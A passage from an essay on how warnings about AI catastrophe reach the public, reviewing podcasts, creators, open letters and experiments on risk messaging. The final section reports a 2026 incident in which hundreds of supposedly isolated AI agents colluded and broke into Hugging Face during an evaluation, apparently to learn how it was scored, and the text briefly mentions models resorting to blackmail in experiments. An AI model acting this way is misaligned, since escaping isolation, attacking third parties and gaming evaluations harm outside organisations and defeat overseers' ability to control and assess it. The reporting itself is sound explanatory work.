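Several things probably helped the hosts influence their viewers. The danger was close, with cases appearing in one state after another within weeks. Viewers could act the same evening by washing their hands or cancelling a trip, whereas the radon campaign required a long series of steps that most households didn't complete. Regular viewers also heard the same host night after night. Bursztyn and colleagues add that few people had firm beliefs about the virus yet, so a host rarely had to change a viewer's mind. Contagion then increased the hosts' effect on health, but not their effect on what viewers thought.

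AI catastrophe resembles early COVID-19 in that people lack firm beliefs about it, at least if they have only recently heard of it, but the two share few other features. Nobody can watch an AI catastrophe approach from state to state. A listener convinced of the danger can write to a legislator or stop using a chatbot, but neither has the immediate personal benefit of avoiding an infection. A podcast that covers AI once a month also gives its audience far less repetition than a nightly programme about a virus. A commentator on AI might still change how worried people are, but the survey of Fox viewers did not measure worry, and the shift of several days in when those viewers changed their behaviour does not show how large a change in worry would be.

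## Who tells the general public about AI catastrophe

Hannity and Carlson were talking about a disease that soon reached their viewers' towns, but worry about AI catastrophe has spread without any such event. Hugo Neri and Fabio Cozman applied the social amplification framework to Twitter posts about AI from 2007 to 2018 to find out when and why people began to connect AI with risk. They found that the risk people associated with AI was mostly existential, and that this idea became popular after the last quarter of 2014. They attributed the change to public statements by experts, not to any disaster.

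Not all of these "experts" specialized in AI. Neri and Cozman cite warnings from 2014 and 2015 by Nick Bostrom, Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell, among others. Of these three, only Russell had a long record of AI research. Bostrom is a borderline case, a philosopher who studied the dangers of AI but did not build AI systems. Hawking was a physicist and clearly counts as a non-specialist commentator. In December 2014, the BBC reported his warning that AI could end mankind.

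The main evidence that these statements caused the change is their timing. Neri and Cozman did not trace who passed the warnings on to whom, which they noted would take a network analysis. There was no accident to provide a rival explanation, as there was in the hard-to-interpret cases of Three Mile Island and Goiânia. But AI was improving quickly in those years, which could have prompted both the statements and the tweets. Extinction dominated only the discussion of AI risk, not of AI in general. Manikonda, Dudley and Kambhampati (2017) compared experts and other users who posted about AI on Twitter, and found both groups optimistic overall, though the experts were more negative.

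### The open letters of 2023

In March 2023 thousands of people, including Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined several hundred researchers and other public figures in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Such letters are easy to report because the signatories are news in themselves and a journalist doesn't have to assess the argument.

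Columnists wrote about the March letter within days. Peggy Noonan, a former speechwriter for President Reagan, argued in the *Wall Street Journal* that a six-month pause was too short, partly because she did not trust the people who run Silicon Valley to police themselves. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist at the *Los Angeles Times*, told his readers that the companies selling AI wanted them to be afraid, because a product that might end the world seems powerful enough to be worth buying. Noonan encouraged concern and Merchant discouraged it, but both gave readers reasons to distrust the companies.

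Later campaigners have looked for support well beyond AI research. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, lists AI researchers, faith leaders, business pioneers, national security staff and actors among the supporters of its Statement on Superintelligence. An actor's signature doesn't strengthen the technical case, but it may attract people who would never read a letter from computer scientists.

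### Podcasts and video channels

A podcast gives a specialist much more room than a column does. In 2025 Joe Rogan, a comedian, and Steven Bartlett, an entrepreneur, each gave a long interview to Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody will ever be able to guarantee control of superintelligent AI. Rogan's interview with Donald Trump drew more than 50 million views on YouTube in the ten days before the 2024 election, according to *How social media creators shape mass politics* (Chmel, Kim and colleagues, 2025). A computer scientist would probably draw far fewer, because a presidential candidate in the last days of a campaign is an exceptional guest.

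*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives a more systematic view of what guests say on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Fridman has done AI research, so he is a specialist acting as an amplification station. The study used a group of language models to extract arguments from his interviews, and two people checked the results for thirty speakers. Of 209 conclusions about existential risk, 106 were pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. A talkative guest can contribute several conclusions to these counts.

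The researchers then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from different speakers. On existential risk, 82 per cent of the pairs contradicted each other, compared with 37 per cent on jobs and 26 per cent on human relationships. An optimist and a pessimist about jobs can often both be right, because some people lose work while others gain it. Regular listeners to the podcast therefore hear both sides of the extinction question about equally. But they also hear experts disagree a great deal, which Kasperson and colleagues expected would make people doubt that anyone understands a hazard.

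Video channels also reach large audiences. Veritasium, a science channel on YouTube, has more than 20 million subscribers, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). ControlAI, a British non-profit organisation that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, reports more than 150 million views of its content on AI risk, 140,000 signatures on its open statement and 50,000 messages to lawmakers through its online tools, or about one signature for every 1,100 views and one message for every 3,000. These ratios are very rough, because one person can account for many views and some of those who signed may never have seen a video. Still, far more people seem to take in a warning than act on it, as with the radon test kits.

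Mox's *The Creator Fellowship*, an advertisement for a training programme for people who make AI safety videos, estimates that each dollar spent on such videos yields about 120 minutes of viewing, or ten minutes for about 8 cents. Mox was arguing for more spending on videos, and its figure doesn't show whether viewers were persuaded or even paying attention.

People interested in funding these videos have debated a measure that multiplies viewing time by scores for the quality of the audience, the fidelity of the message and how well it fits the funder's aims. The scores depend on judgement, and critics have pointed out that the result still measures what viewers watched rather than what they did afterwards.

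### Arguments for worrying less

Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, analyzed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals. One of the main disputes they identified was whether to slow AI development down or speed it up. Many commentators who want to speed it up dampen concern about catastrophe, and many who want to slow it down amplify that concern. But some of the people who most dislike talk of extinction are also harsh critics of AI companies.

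One of these critics, Ed Zitron, runs a public relations firm and hosts the podcast *Better Offline*, where he argues that generative AI is unreliable, loses money and owes its reputation to hype. If he is right, there is little reason to fear that it will overpower humanity. The best support for this view is that many of the grandest claims about AI come from companies with something to sell. The Philadelphia Inquirer also reports that most AI experts see no scientific support for claims that AI is an imminent danger to humanity. They think doomsday forecasts overestimate existing technology and underestimate the complexity of the real world.

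But the words "imminent" and "existing" limit what we can conclude from this. People who warn of extinction mostly fear systems that nobody has built yet, and AI has improved so fast that its limits in one year are a poor guide to its limits in the next. Financial losses don't show that AI is safe either, since a technology can ruin its investors and still be dangerous.

Yann LeCun, a leading AI researcher, made a stronger case on Fridman's podcast, because it does not depend on AI staying weak. As Koçak and colleagues reconstruct it, he expects people's own AI assistants to block attempts by other AIs to manipulate them, much as a spam filter blocks junk mail. He adds that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies, and that advances in AI will spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. These arguments depend on early failures being small enough to recover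 from. A history of successful countermeasures is good evidence about dangers that arrive gradually, but much weaker evidence about one that might not allow a second attempt.

Another argument that dampens concern is that the warnings serve the people who give them. Marc Andreessen made this argument in his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, using a comparison to Prohibition in the United States. Baptists campaigned against alcohol because they sincerely thought it harmful, while bootleggers wanted it banned so they could profit from selling it illegally. Andreessen thought that some of those calling for AI regulation were Baptists and that others, including the heads of some AI companies, were bootleggers who would profit from rules that kept out smaller competitors. The suspicion was reasonable, because the heads of three leading companies had just signed the extinction statement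 and large companies can usually bear the cost of regulation more easily than small ones.

Andreessen's argument applies to his own side too. According to Transformer's *How to buy an AI 'grassroots' movement*, he and his business partner Ben Horowitz are among the main donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports the AI industry. If a financial interest discredits a warning, it should also discredit reassurance. The argument also explains some campaigners' conduct much better than others'. A company might want a licensing system that only it could afford, but it would gain little from the ban on superintelligence that ControlAI wants.

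A third group of critics thinks the harms AI is already doing deserve more attention. In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao describes low-paid workers in Kenya who read disturbing text so that OpenAI could filter it. She criticizes both people who expect AI to save the world and people who expect it to destroy the world, since both make the companies' project seem momentous. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) notes that the foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The best case for this view is that present harms have identifiable victims, and regulators can start on them without settling any argument about superintelligence.

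This is a reason to worry less about catastrophe only if attention to one kind of harm reduces attention to the other, which researchers have tested in experiments. There is little sign that extinction has crowded out other risks in news coverage. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used a language model to extract 47,731 descriptions of negative impacts from English-language news articles in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They sorted these into six types of risk, and existential risk came fifth, ahead of only environmental risk. Their sample left out articles behind paywalls, so it under-represents some influential newspapers. Even so, the sharp contrast with Neri and Cozman's Twitter results suggests that people who get their AI news from newspapers may develop quite different fears from people who get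 it from social media.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), the same three researchers found that right-leaning American outlets wrote most about criminals and other malicious people misusing AI, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about its social, economic and environmental harms. Neither side had made extinction its main AI story, so worry about catastrophe may not yet be partisan in the way worry about the climate is.

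### Arguments for worrying more

Yampolskiy argues that nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligent system. Koçak and colleagues lay out his reasoning. A system that keeps learning and changes its own code would have to stay free of dangerous errors for as long as it runs, and nobody has ever kept complex software free of errors indefinitely. Mathematical proofs about a program can approach certainty but never reach it, and they fall furthest short when the program rewrites itself. Yampolskiy therefore compares permanent safety to a perpetual motion machine. A company can repair the damage and try again after an ordinary cyberattack, but nobody could do that after human extinction.

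Yampolskiy's argument is weakest in demanding perfect safety. No aircraft or bridge is guaranteed never to fail, and people use them because the risk is low enough. To justify a stricter standard for AI, he also has to claim that a single failure could be fatal. He and LeCun both regard extinction as unacceptable and broadly agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. A listener who hears only one of them could easily miss how much depends on those two predictions.

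ControlAI presents a simpler version to the public, that no method exists to control AI that is smarter than humans and that companies are racing to build it anyway. Ian Hogarth, an investor in AI companies, had set out the argument about racing in the *Financial Times* in April 2023. A company that slows down for safety may lose to one that doesn't, so even managers who fear the technology have a reason to hurry. If the technology is dangerous, the race makes companies less likely to take the time to make it safe, though the race isn't itself evidence of danger. That June the British government chose Hogarth to lead its AI taskforce, so his essay could have affected policy whether or not it worried the newspaper's readers.

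Campaigners also appeal to the authority of the people building AI. ControlAI points out that leading scientists and the heads of AI companies have warned that AI could cause human extinction. It makes sense for people who cannot judge the technical arguments to listen to those who can, especially when those experts stand to lose something by giving the warning. A resignation seen by millions in September 2026 had a similar appeal.

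But commentators can drop the qualifications from expert opinion when they pass it on. Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google, and Aza Raskin began their 2023 talk *The AI Dilemma* by saying that half of AI researchers put the chance of extinction from loss of control at 10 per cent or more. That figure came from a 2022 survey that only about 17 per cent of the invited researchers answered, and only some of them answered that question. It therefore described a much smaller group than the audience would have assumed.

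### What happened when people followed new creators

The best evidence on whether creators change their followers' views comes from an experiment on American politics. Chmel and colleagues recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube, and between August and December 2024 encouraged some of them to follow five creators they did not already follow. One group received progressive creators who talked mainly about politics. Another received creators who usually made videos about subjects such as food, fashion or history, but occasionally explained a policy issue from a progressive angle. A third received creators who avoided politics, and a control group received no recommendations. (A further group got short political messages by text and email.)

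The strength of the encouragement also varied at random. Some participants received only recommendations, others could earn $1 for each creator they followed, and others could earn $20 on each of nine quizzes about the creators' videos.

This is an encouragement design, in which researchers randomly invite or pay some people to follow a source, then compare everyone invited with everyone not invited. People who ignore the invitation stay in the comparison because leaving them out would bring back the self-selection problem in the study of Jim Gandy's weather reports in South Carolina.

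The quizzes were by far the most effective encouragement. Participants who could earn $20 reported watching 11 to 15 videos per creator, so the researchers based their main results on this group. Just before the election, those following either kind of progressive creator held policy views 0.10 to 0.15 standard deviations to the left of those following non-political creators. A shift of 0.1 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of a group to the left of about 54 per cent of it. This is a small change, but at least as large as the typical effect of political advertising or campaign contact.

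Much of this gap arose because people who followed non-political creators moved to the right, perhaps because the payments led them to spend more time on social media during the campaign. The policy views of people who followed progressive creators hardly changed relative to the control group. But on a broader measure, which included party preferences and, in January, donations to charities, they moved to the left by up to 0.1 standard deviations relative to the control group. The gap in policy views had closed by January, but people who had followed progressive creators still favoured liberal causes when they chose where the researchers should donate $100.

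After correcting for the many outcomes they tested, the researchers put the chance that some of the results on policy and party were false positives as high as 30 per cent. Some of them also managed the programme that paid many of the creators, though they had no access to the data. The researchers mention a different team's month-long experiment with college students on TikTok, which found no change in attitudes.

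The experiment found no consistent change in which issues people considered most important, how far they trusted institutions or how much they took part in politics. Creators may therefore be better at changing opinions on an issue than at convincing people that it is important. But these creators covered the climate, democracy, the economy and health during a presidential campaign, when participants were hearing about politics from many other sources. A channel that covered AI every week might do more to make its audience consider the issue important.

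Creators who seldom discussed politics changed policy views about as much as political creators did, although only 20 per cent of their videos were political, compared with 77 per cent of the political creators' videos. Participants also rated the less political creators as more trustworthy. Chmel and colleagues attribute this to parasocial relationships, in which viewers feel close to someone who does not know them. A creator talks informally to the camera, tells personal stories and answers comments, which makes the relationship seem mutual. After a few months, participants felt very or extremely connected to about a quarter of the creators they had been paid to watch. Someone who has come to trust a creator this way may accept a claim about AI with little scrutiny, even if the creator earned that trust through years of cooking videos.

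The effects were larger among people who felt more connected to their creators. But the researchers asked about this after people had watched the videos, so participants may have warmed to creators because they agreed with them. Followers can also lose interest when a creator changes subject. Chmel and colleagues cite a study of Instagram influencers who suddenly turned to politics after the Israel–Hamas conflict began. Their loyal followers then engaged with them less. A cookery channel that started warning of extinction might also lose part of its audience.

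People who have listened to a podcast for years probably trust its host more than these participants trusted creators who were new to them, so the host could influence them more. They may also have already absorbed most of the host's opinions, so that another episode changes very little.

### Who pays for the message

AI safety groups are recruiting creators whose audiences already trust them. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the groups tend to approach science educators and people who already post about AI, including Catherine Goetze, who posts tips on TikTok about using AI, and the hosts of Veritasium. Some of the groups want an immediate halt to work on superintelligent AI, while others mainly want people to realise that time to act may be running out. Creators who are approached may not be paid, and they may decline or already hold the same views.

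Mox offers money more directly. It planned to pay twenty people to make videos and podcasts on AI safety full time for three months. That is closer to the programme behind many of the creators in the 2024 experiment than to buying a single advertisement. The programme paid them to make about ten videos each, in their own style, over a year.

The industry has much more money to spend. In October 2025 a group called Build American AI was preparing a multimillion-dollar advertising campaign for federal rather than state regulation, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). The group is an offshoot of Leading the Future, which planned to spend tens of millions of dollars on the 2026 midterm elections. Transformer found that Leading the Future had given Build American AI $500,000 by the end of 2025, and had raised at least $50 million from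 Andreessen and Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna.

Build American AI gathered a mailing list mostly through paid advertisements, then described the list as evidence of grassroots support. Transformer notes that the other side does something similar. Public First Action, which favours stronger safeguards, presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech", although its only disclosed donor is Anthropic, then valued at $380 billion.

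It is much harder to find out what individual creators earn. Federal law does not require them to disclose payments for political promotion, according to a Semafor article on influencer disclosures in California. Official records of such spending often give only vague headings such as consulting or digital services. California's disclosure laws, signed in 2023, reveal more. Rob Flaherty, Kamala Harris's digital chief in the 2024 presidential campaign, said some creators asked the campaign for thousands of dollars for an endorsement and threatened to endorse Trump if it didn't pay. Those were prices for a presidential endorsement, so they give only a rough idea of what a video about AI might cost.

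Without disclosure, viewers may not realise that a familiar creator is passing on a campaign's message. In the experiment by Chmel and colleagues, people who followed the mostly non-political creators did not notice their social media becoming more political or more liberal, even though those creators were paid to discuss policy.

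## Experiments that showed people messages about AI catastrophe

The experiment with social media creators was about American politics, so it cannot show how people respond to a warning that AI might kill everyone. Other researchers have tested such warnings by giving people headlines, articles, videos or a talk and asking for their views afterwards.

### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

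The largest study tested the common complaint that extinction warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made this complaint, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes its statement that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Luccioni and LaCroix (2026) develop the complaint in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*. They argue that when public debate focuses on whether a future system might escape human control, people stop asking who owns the data, who uses up the water and electricity, and who gets the profits. They also argue that talk of catastrophe turns political disputes into engineering problems, on which company insiders have the most authority. Like Andreessen, they add that it can justify rules that favour the largest companies.

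Luccioni and LaCroix also report that opposition to data centres was among the most bipartisan issues in the November 2026 midterm elections, and that several cities, states and countries have halted construction. Local harms evidently remained a political issue, although opposition might have been stronger without talk of extinction. The same doubt applies to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), which judges the distraction argument largely unsupported because attention to immediate concerns has held steady or grown alongside discussion of extinction. Both could have grown because AI was in the news more. To test whether one displaces the other, researchers need a comparison group that has not heard warnings about extinction.

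Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all Americans except for 1,500 British participants in the second. One group saw five headlines, each with a few opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group saw headlines about immediate harms, a third saw headlines about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

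Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed these ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

| Rating | February | May | June |
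|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28* | not measured | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18* | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Five headlines therefore made people rate AI as more capable of destroying humanity, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The only sign of distraction is the fall of 0.42 in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in June, when the sample was larger and each participant rated all the statements about each kind of outcome instead of just one. The June result implies a 95 per cent range of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a large distraction effect on that measure is unlikely.

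The ratings themselves are less reliable than the differences between groups. For the capability question, participants rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" an outcome, which combines what AI could do with what it will do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added the separate questions. Participants also thought that existential harms, if they happened, would have about the same impact as immediate ones. That would be a strange answer from someone picturing the end of humanity, which suggests that some people did not take the question literally.

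A more important limitation is that people can raise their ratings of every danger at once, whereas a legislature has limited time and a foundation has limited money, so attending to one danger can easily leave less for another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the result is evidence against distraction in individuals but leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention, which are largely what Luccioni and LaCroix worry about. The forum post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* therefore went too far in treating the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, where she said discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the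 expense of alertness to present ones.

### How far a single warning moves people

The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to make the public aware of threats to humanity's survival, made an early attempt to measure the effect of real media coverage. Georgiadis (2023), in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public*, ran ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants answered the same questions before and after reading a news article or watching a video about the danger. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Videos raised it more than articles did.

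Participants also listed the three events they thought most likely to wipe out humanity. Depending on the item, between 26 and 64 per cent added AI to the list afterwards or moved it up. This measure was almost certain to show an effect. Georgiadis counted everyone who moved AI up but did not subtract anyone who moved it down, so random changes of mind would look like rising awareness. Participants who had just read an article about AI and extinction could also easily guess what the researcher wanted to hear when asked again what might cause extinction.

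In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory repeated the exercise with 350 Americans and seven new items. The average extinction estimate rose by 4 to 11 percentage points, and concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 10. Because two items from Fox News raised concern least, the Observatory suggested that trusted outlets were more persuasive. But the outlet cannot explain why two articles in *Time* had different effects. The one by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of shutting down advanced AI development, produced the largest rise in the extinction estimate, while the one by Otto Barten and Roman Yampolskiy produced one of the smallest.

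The Observatory tested non-specialist commentators in its first round, which included a clip of Elon Musk and a video by PewDiePie, a YouTube entertainer. But their scripts differed from the other messages. If PewDiePie's viewers had changed their opinions more than readers of the *Washington Post*, the reason could have been the speaker, the script, the length or the pictures.

Neither round had a control group. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk* describes an experiment that did, from Johanna Roniger's master's dissertation at Oxford. She randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles or none. All three articles explained how advanced AI could lead to catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One covered only the danger, another emphasised promising efforts to reduce it, and the third moved from fear to hope.

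The frightening article most increased people's ratings of the risk and their support for a proposed six-month pause in AI development. Among its readers, 9 per cent called the existential risk from AI "extremely high", compared with 2 per cent of the control group. All three versions of the article increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI, and the differences between them were too small to be reliable. If anything, the hopeful article did slightly better, apparently because it made regulation seem more likely to work. Radon campaigners had a similar problem, since frightened householders often did not know what to do.

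Roniger warns that she tested too many things without firm hypotheses. She also used only one article of each kind, so some other feature of the text could have caused the differences in readers' responses. The comparison with people who read nothing is more reliable, so this modest student project is better evidence than the Observatory's surveys that a warning can raise concern.

In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that a model "thinks", affects people's views of it. Between January and May 2026 they recruited Americans with no background in computer science and randomly assigned them different reading packets. Human-sounding language made little or no difference to their views. This is slight evidence against the idea that symbols are the main thing that amplifies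 a risk, but the design made poor use of the comparison, because the packets were sober explanatory texts and the changes of wording were much subtler than "Frankenstein food".

To check that reading could change anyone's mind, the researchers gave another group a "Doomsday" packet. It contained extracts from an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a newspaper article about Geoffrey Hinton's warnings on leaving Google, and a report of experiments in which AI models resorted to blackmail. The 97 people whose answers counted became much more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident that testing can make AI safe. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they became more worried about humans losing control of AI, the question closest to catastrophe.

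Hou and colleagues compared these 97 people's answers only with the same people's earlier answers, not with those of the hundreds who read the neutral packets. The questions about safety testing and loss of control also differed before and after the reading, and always came in the same order. If the later questions about testing invited more doubtful answers, confidence would have seemed to fall whatever people had read. The result on society's overall prospects does not have this problem, since it came from a single question.

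### A Harvard audience changes its mind

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what an audience thought before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then put counterarguments to him in a 35-minute conversation. Audience questions followed.

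Respondents in both surveys estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power if companies carried on largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people matched across both surveys, the average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people's answers did not change: 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one. The median moved up by one answer option, from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The share who agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority rose from 93 to 96 per cent, and the share who agreed strongly rose from 73 to 85 per cent.

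This audience was very unusual. When a 2023 survey asked AI researchers a similar question, their average answer was 16 per cent and their median was 5 per cent. People who spend an evening at a talk about AI killing everyone are likely to find the subject plausible already, or at least interesting. They might be easier to persuade than the public because they are sympathetic, or harder because they have heard the arguments before, so the result is not a reliable guide to the size of the effect on other people. The comparison also leaves out about half of the roughly 180 people in the room. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced.

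The study had no control group, so it is also unclear how much of the rise came from the arguments. After listening to a speaker for an hour, people may give the answer he argued for out of politeness, even in an anonymous survey. Giving the same two surveys to a second audience, before and after a talk on black holes, would have shown how much answers change without a talk about AI. The speaker and the moderator wrote the study themselves, although they acknowledge most of these weaknesses.

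The most useful finding is that newcomers to the subject raised their estimates more than people who knew it well. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about it, 9 raised their estimate and nobody lowered it, for an average rise of 12 points. Among the 32 who had heard a great deal, the average rise was 3 points. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and 2 lowered it. The groups began with similar estimates, so the experts were not too near the top of the scale to rise. A general wish to please the speaker doesn't easily explain the pattern either, unless newcomers feel it more strongly. With groups this small the pattern is only a hint, but it fits the suggestion that Hannity and Carlson were influential partly because viewers had no settled beliefs about the virus. A podcast episode may affect listeners who are new to AI catastrophe more than listeners who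 have already heard many episodes about it.

### The case against talking about extinction

Some people who want stronger rules for AI think campaigners should mostly leave extinction out of their messages. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) accept that AI could cause human extinction, but argue that saying so does not get the public to act. They give three psychological reasons. People push away reminders of their own death. People also underestimate exponential growth, so scenarios where AI improves ever faster feel unrealistic. Finally, people engage most with things they can relate to their own lives, so a teenager harmed by a chatbot is much easier to grasp than a takeover by superintelligent machines.

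They add that three years of prominent warnings have produced no mass movement. Polls consistently found that about 60 per cent of people were concerned about loss of control over AI, yet the public ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change and unemployment. In risk research terms, concern was fairly high but salience was low. This describes the polls fairly, but it does not show that a different message would have done better.

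In October 2025, a team surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative. The survey tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, people saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Overall, jobs ranked first, children second and existential risk last. The paper's abstract calls existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", but in the results it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

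This method is good at ranking messages, but it does not measure how effective each one is. One message must come last even if all of them persuade people. Everyone in the survey saw messages, so the results cannot show whether the extinction messages had no effect, a small effect, or a considerable effect that was still smaller than that of the messages about jobs. The team also did not check whether anyone signed or wrote anything, and people are not always good judges of what would move them. In Roniger's experiment, articles about catastrophe did increase support for regulation compared with reading nothing. Both results can be right, because nearby harms may persuade more people while warnings of catastrophe still persuade some.

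The psychological explanation also fits the details less well than the authors suggest. Messages about AI and weapons of mass destruction did better than those about inequality, mental health or extinction. If people recoil from reminders of death, they should also have recoiled from the messages about weapons, and from the stories of chatbot-related suicides that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend. A lack of personal connection explains the pattern better. People can picture a bomb or a bereaved family. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) describes focus groups in which warnings about future AI seemed less far-fetched once participants had heard about a real break-in. Extinction may be a weak theme mainly when the message gives people nothing to picture.

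There is also little evidence that worry about jobs leads to action. In Trippenbach and colleagues' own focus groups, people cared deeply about losing work to AI but seldom connected this with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Trippenbach and colleagues also count *The Day After* as proof that a film can mobilise the public against a danger, and argue that memories of bombed cities made nuclear war easier to imagine than an AI takeover. The surveys at the time found that the film had changed people's feelings and intentions but not their views on policy, so it is not a clear example of either success or failure.

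All four authors work in or near campaigning. Two are at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI risks. One is at Blue State, a campaign agency, and one is at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They know from experience what gets a response, but they also have a professional interest in concluding that campaigns need better messages. Their ranking is useful to someone who can afford only one advertisement, but a podcast host with three hours to fill doesn't have to choose a single message.

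### Who speaks, and how long it lasts

None of these experiments tested whether the speaker matters. Headlines have no speaker, the Harvard audience heard only Soares, and the Observatory's clips changed the speaker and the argument together. The closest randomised evidence concerns AI's effect on the environment. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans short texts on the subject, some favourable and others unfavourable, and attributed each at random to either a scientist or a journalist. A control group read nothing.

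The content of the text strongly affected people's views. On a scale from −100 to 100, an unfavourable text made people rate AI's environmental impact 30 points worse when it came from the news and 28 points worse when it came from a scientist. Favourable texts improved the rating by about 20 points from either source. Across all the outcomes, the messenger clearly affected only how much people wanted an AI-enabled fridge. The unfavourable texts also lowered expectations of AI's effect on humanity in general by about 10 points, so a warning about one harm can affect people's view of AI as a whole.

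Podcast hosts may still have influence of their own. Brodeur and colleagues compared two labels, and both relied on scientists' authority, because the journalist was reporting what scientists had found. Neither messenger was someone participants had listened to for years. The followers of social media creators reported feeling close to particular people, and a label on a short text cannot reproduce that closeness.

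No published study appears to have randomly assigned people to receive the same warning about AI catastrophe from an AI researcher, the chief executive of an AI company or a podcast host they already follow. Without such an experiment, researchers can't tell whether a famous host makes an argument more persuasive or only brings it a larger audience.

None of the experiments on catastrophe followed up with participants weeks later, either. Georgiadis cites earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, but did not measure this herself. The best reason to expect some persistence is a pair of experiments on newspaper opinion pieces, published in 2018 by Alexander Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby. They randomly assigned members of the public and policy professionals to read one of five opinion pieces, or none. Readers moved towards the writer's position, and a month later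 they were still closer to it than people who had read nothing. Democrats and Republicans moved by similar amounts.

Those opinion pieces argued for particular policies, and a reader can adopt a position on a policy and keep it. Worry may fade faster, as it did in the climate polls after coverage declined and politicians turned to other subjects. Readers of the opinion pieces also weren't shown an opposing argument soon afterward, whereas someone who hears Yampolskiy on a podcast one week may hear LeCun the next.

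## A break-in few people heard of and a resignation seen by millions

Researchers showed the people in those experiments a warning. Outside experiments, some news about AI danger can reach far more people than other news, as two events in 2026 show. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, and most participants in focus groups the following month had never heard of it. In September, a researcher resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could kill everyone, and his post drew more than 100 million views. The break-in was better evidence about how AI systems behave, but senators were talking about the resignation within two days, although it added just one more specialist's judgement to several similar ones.

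### A break-in with a small audience

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had been in contact with one another, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot".

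Lichtenberg (2026) reports in the *Fortune* article *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter. The signatories, who included OpenAI's chief scientist and co-founders of Anthropic, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development.

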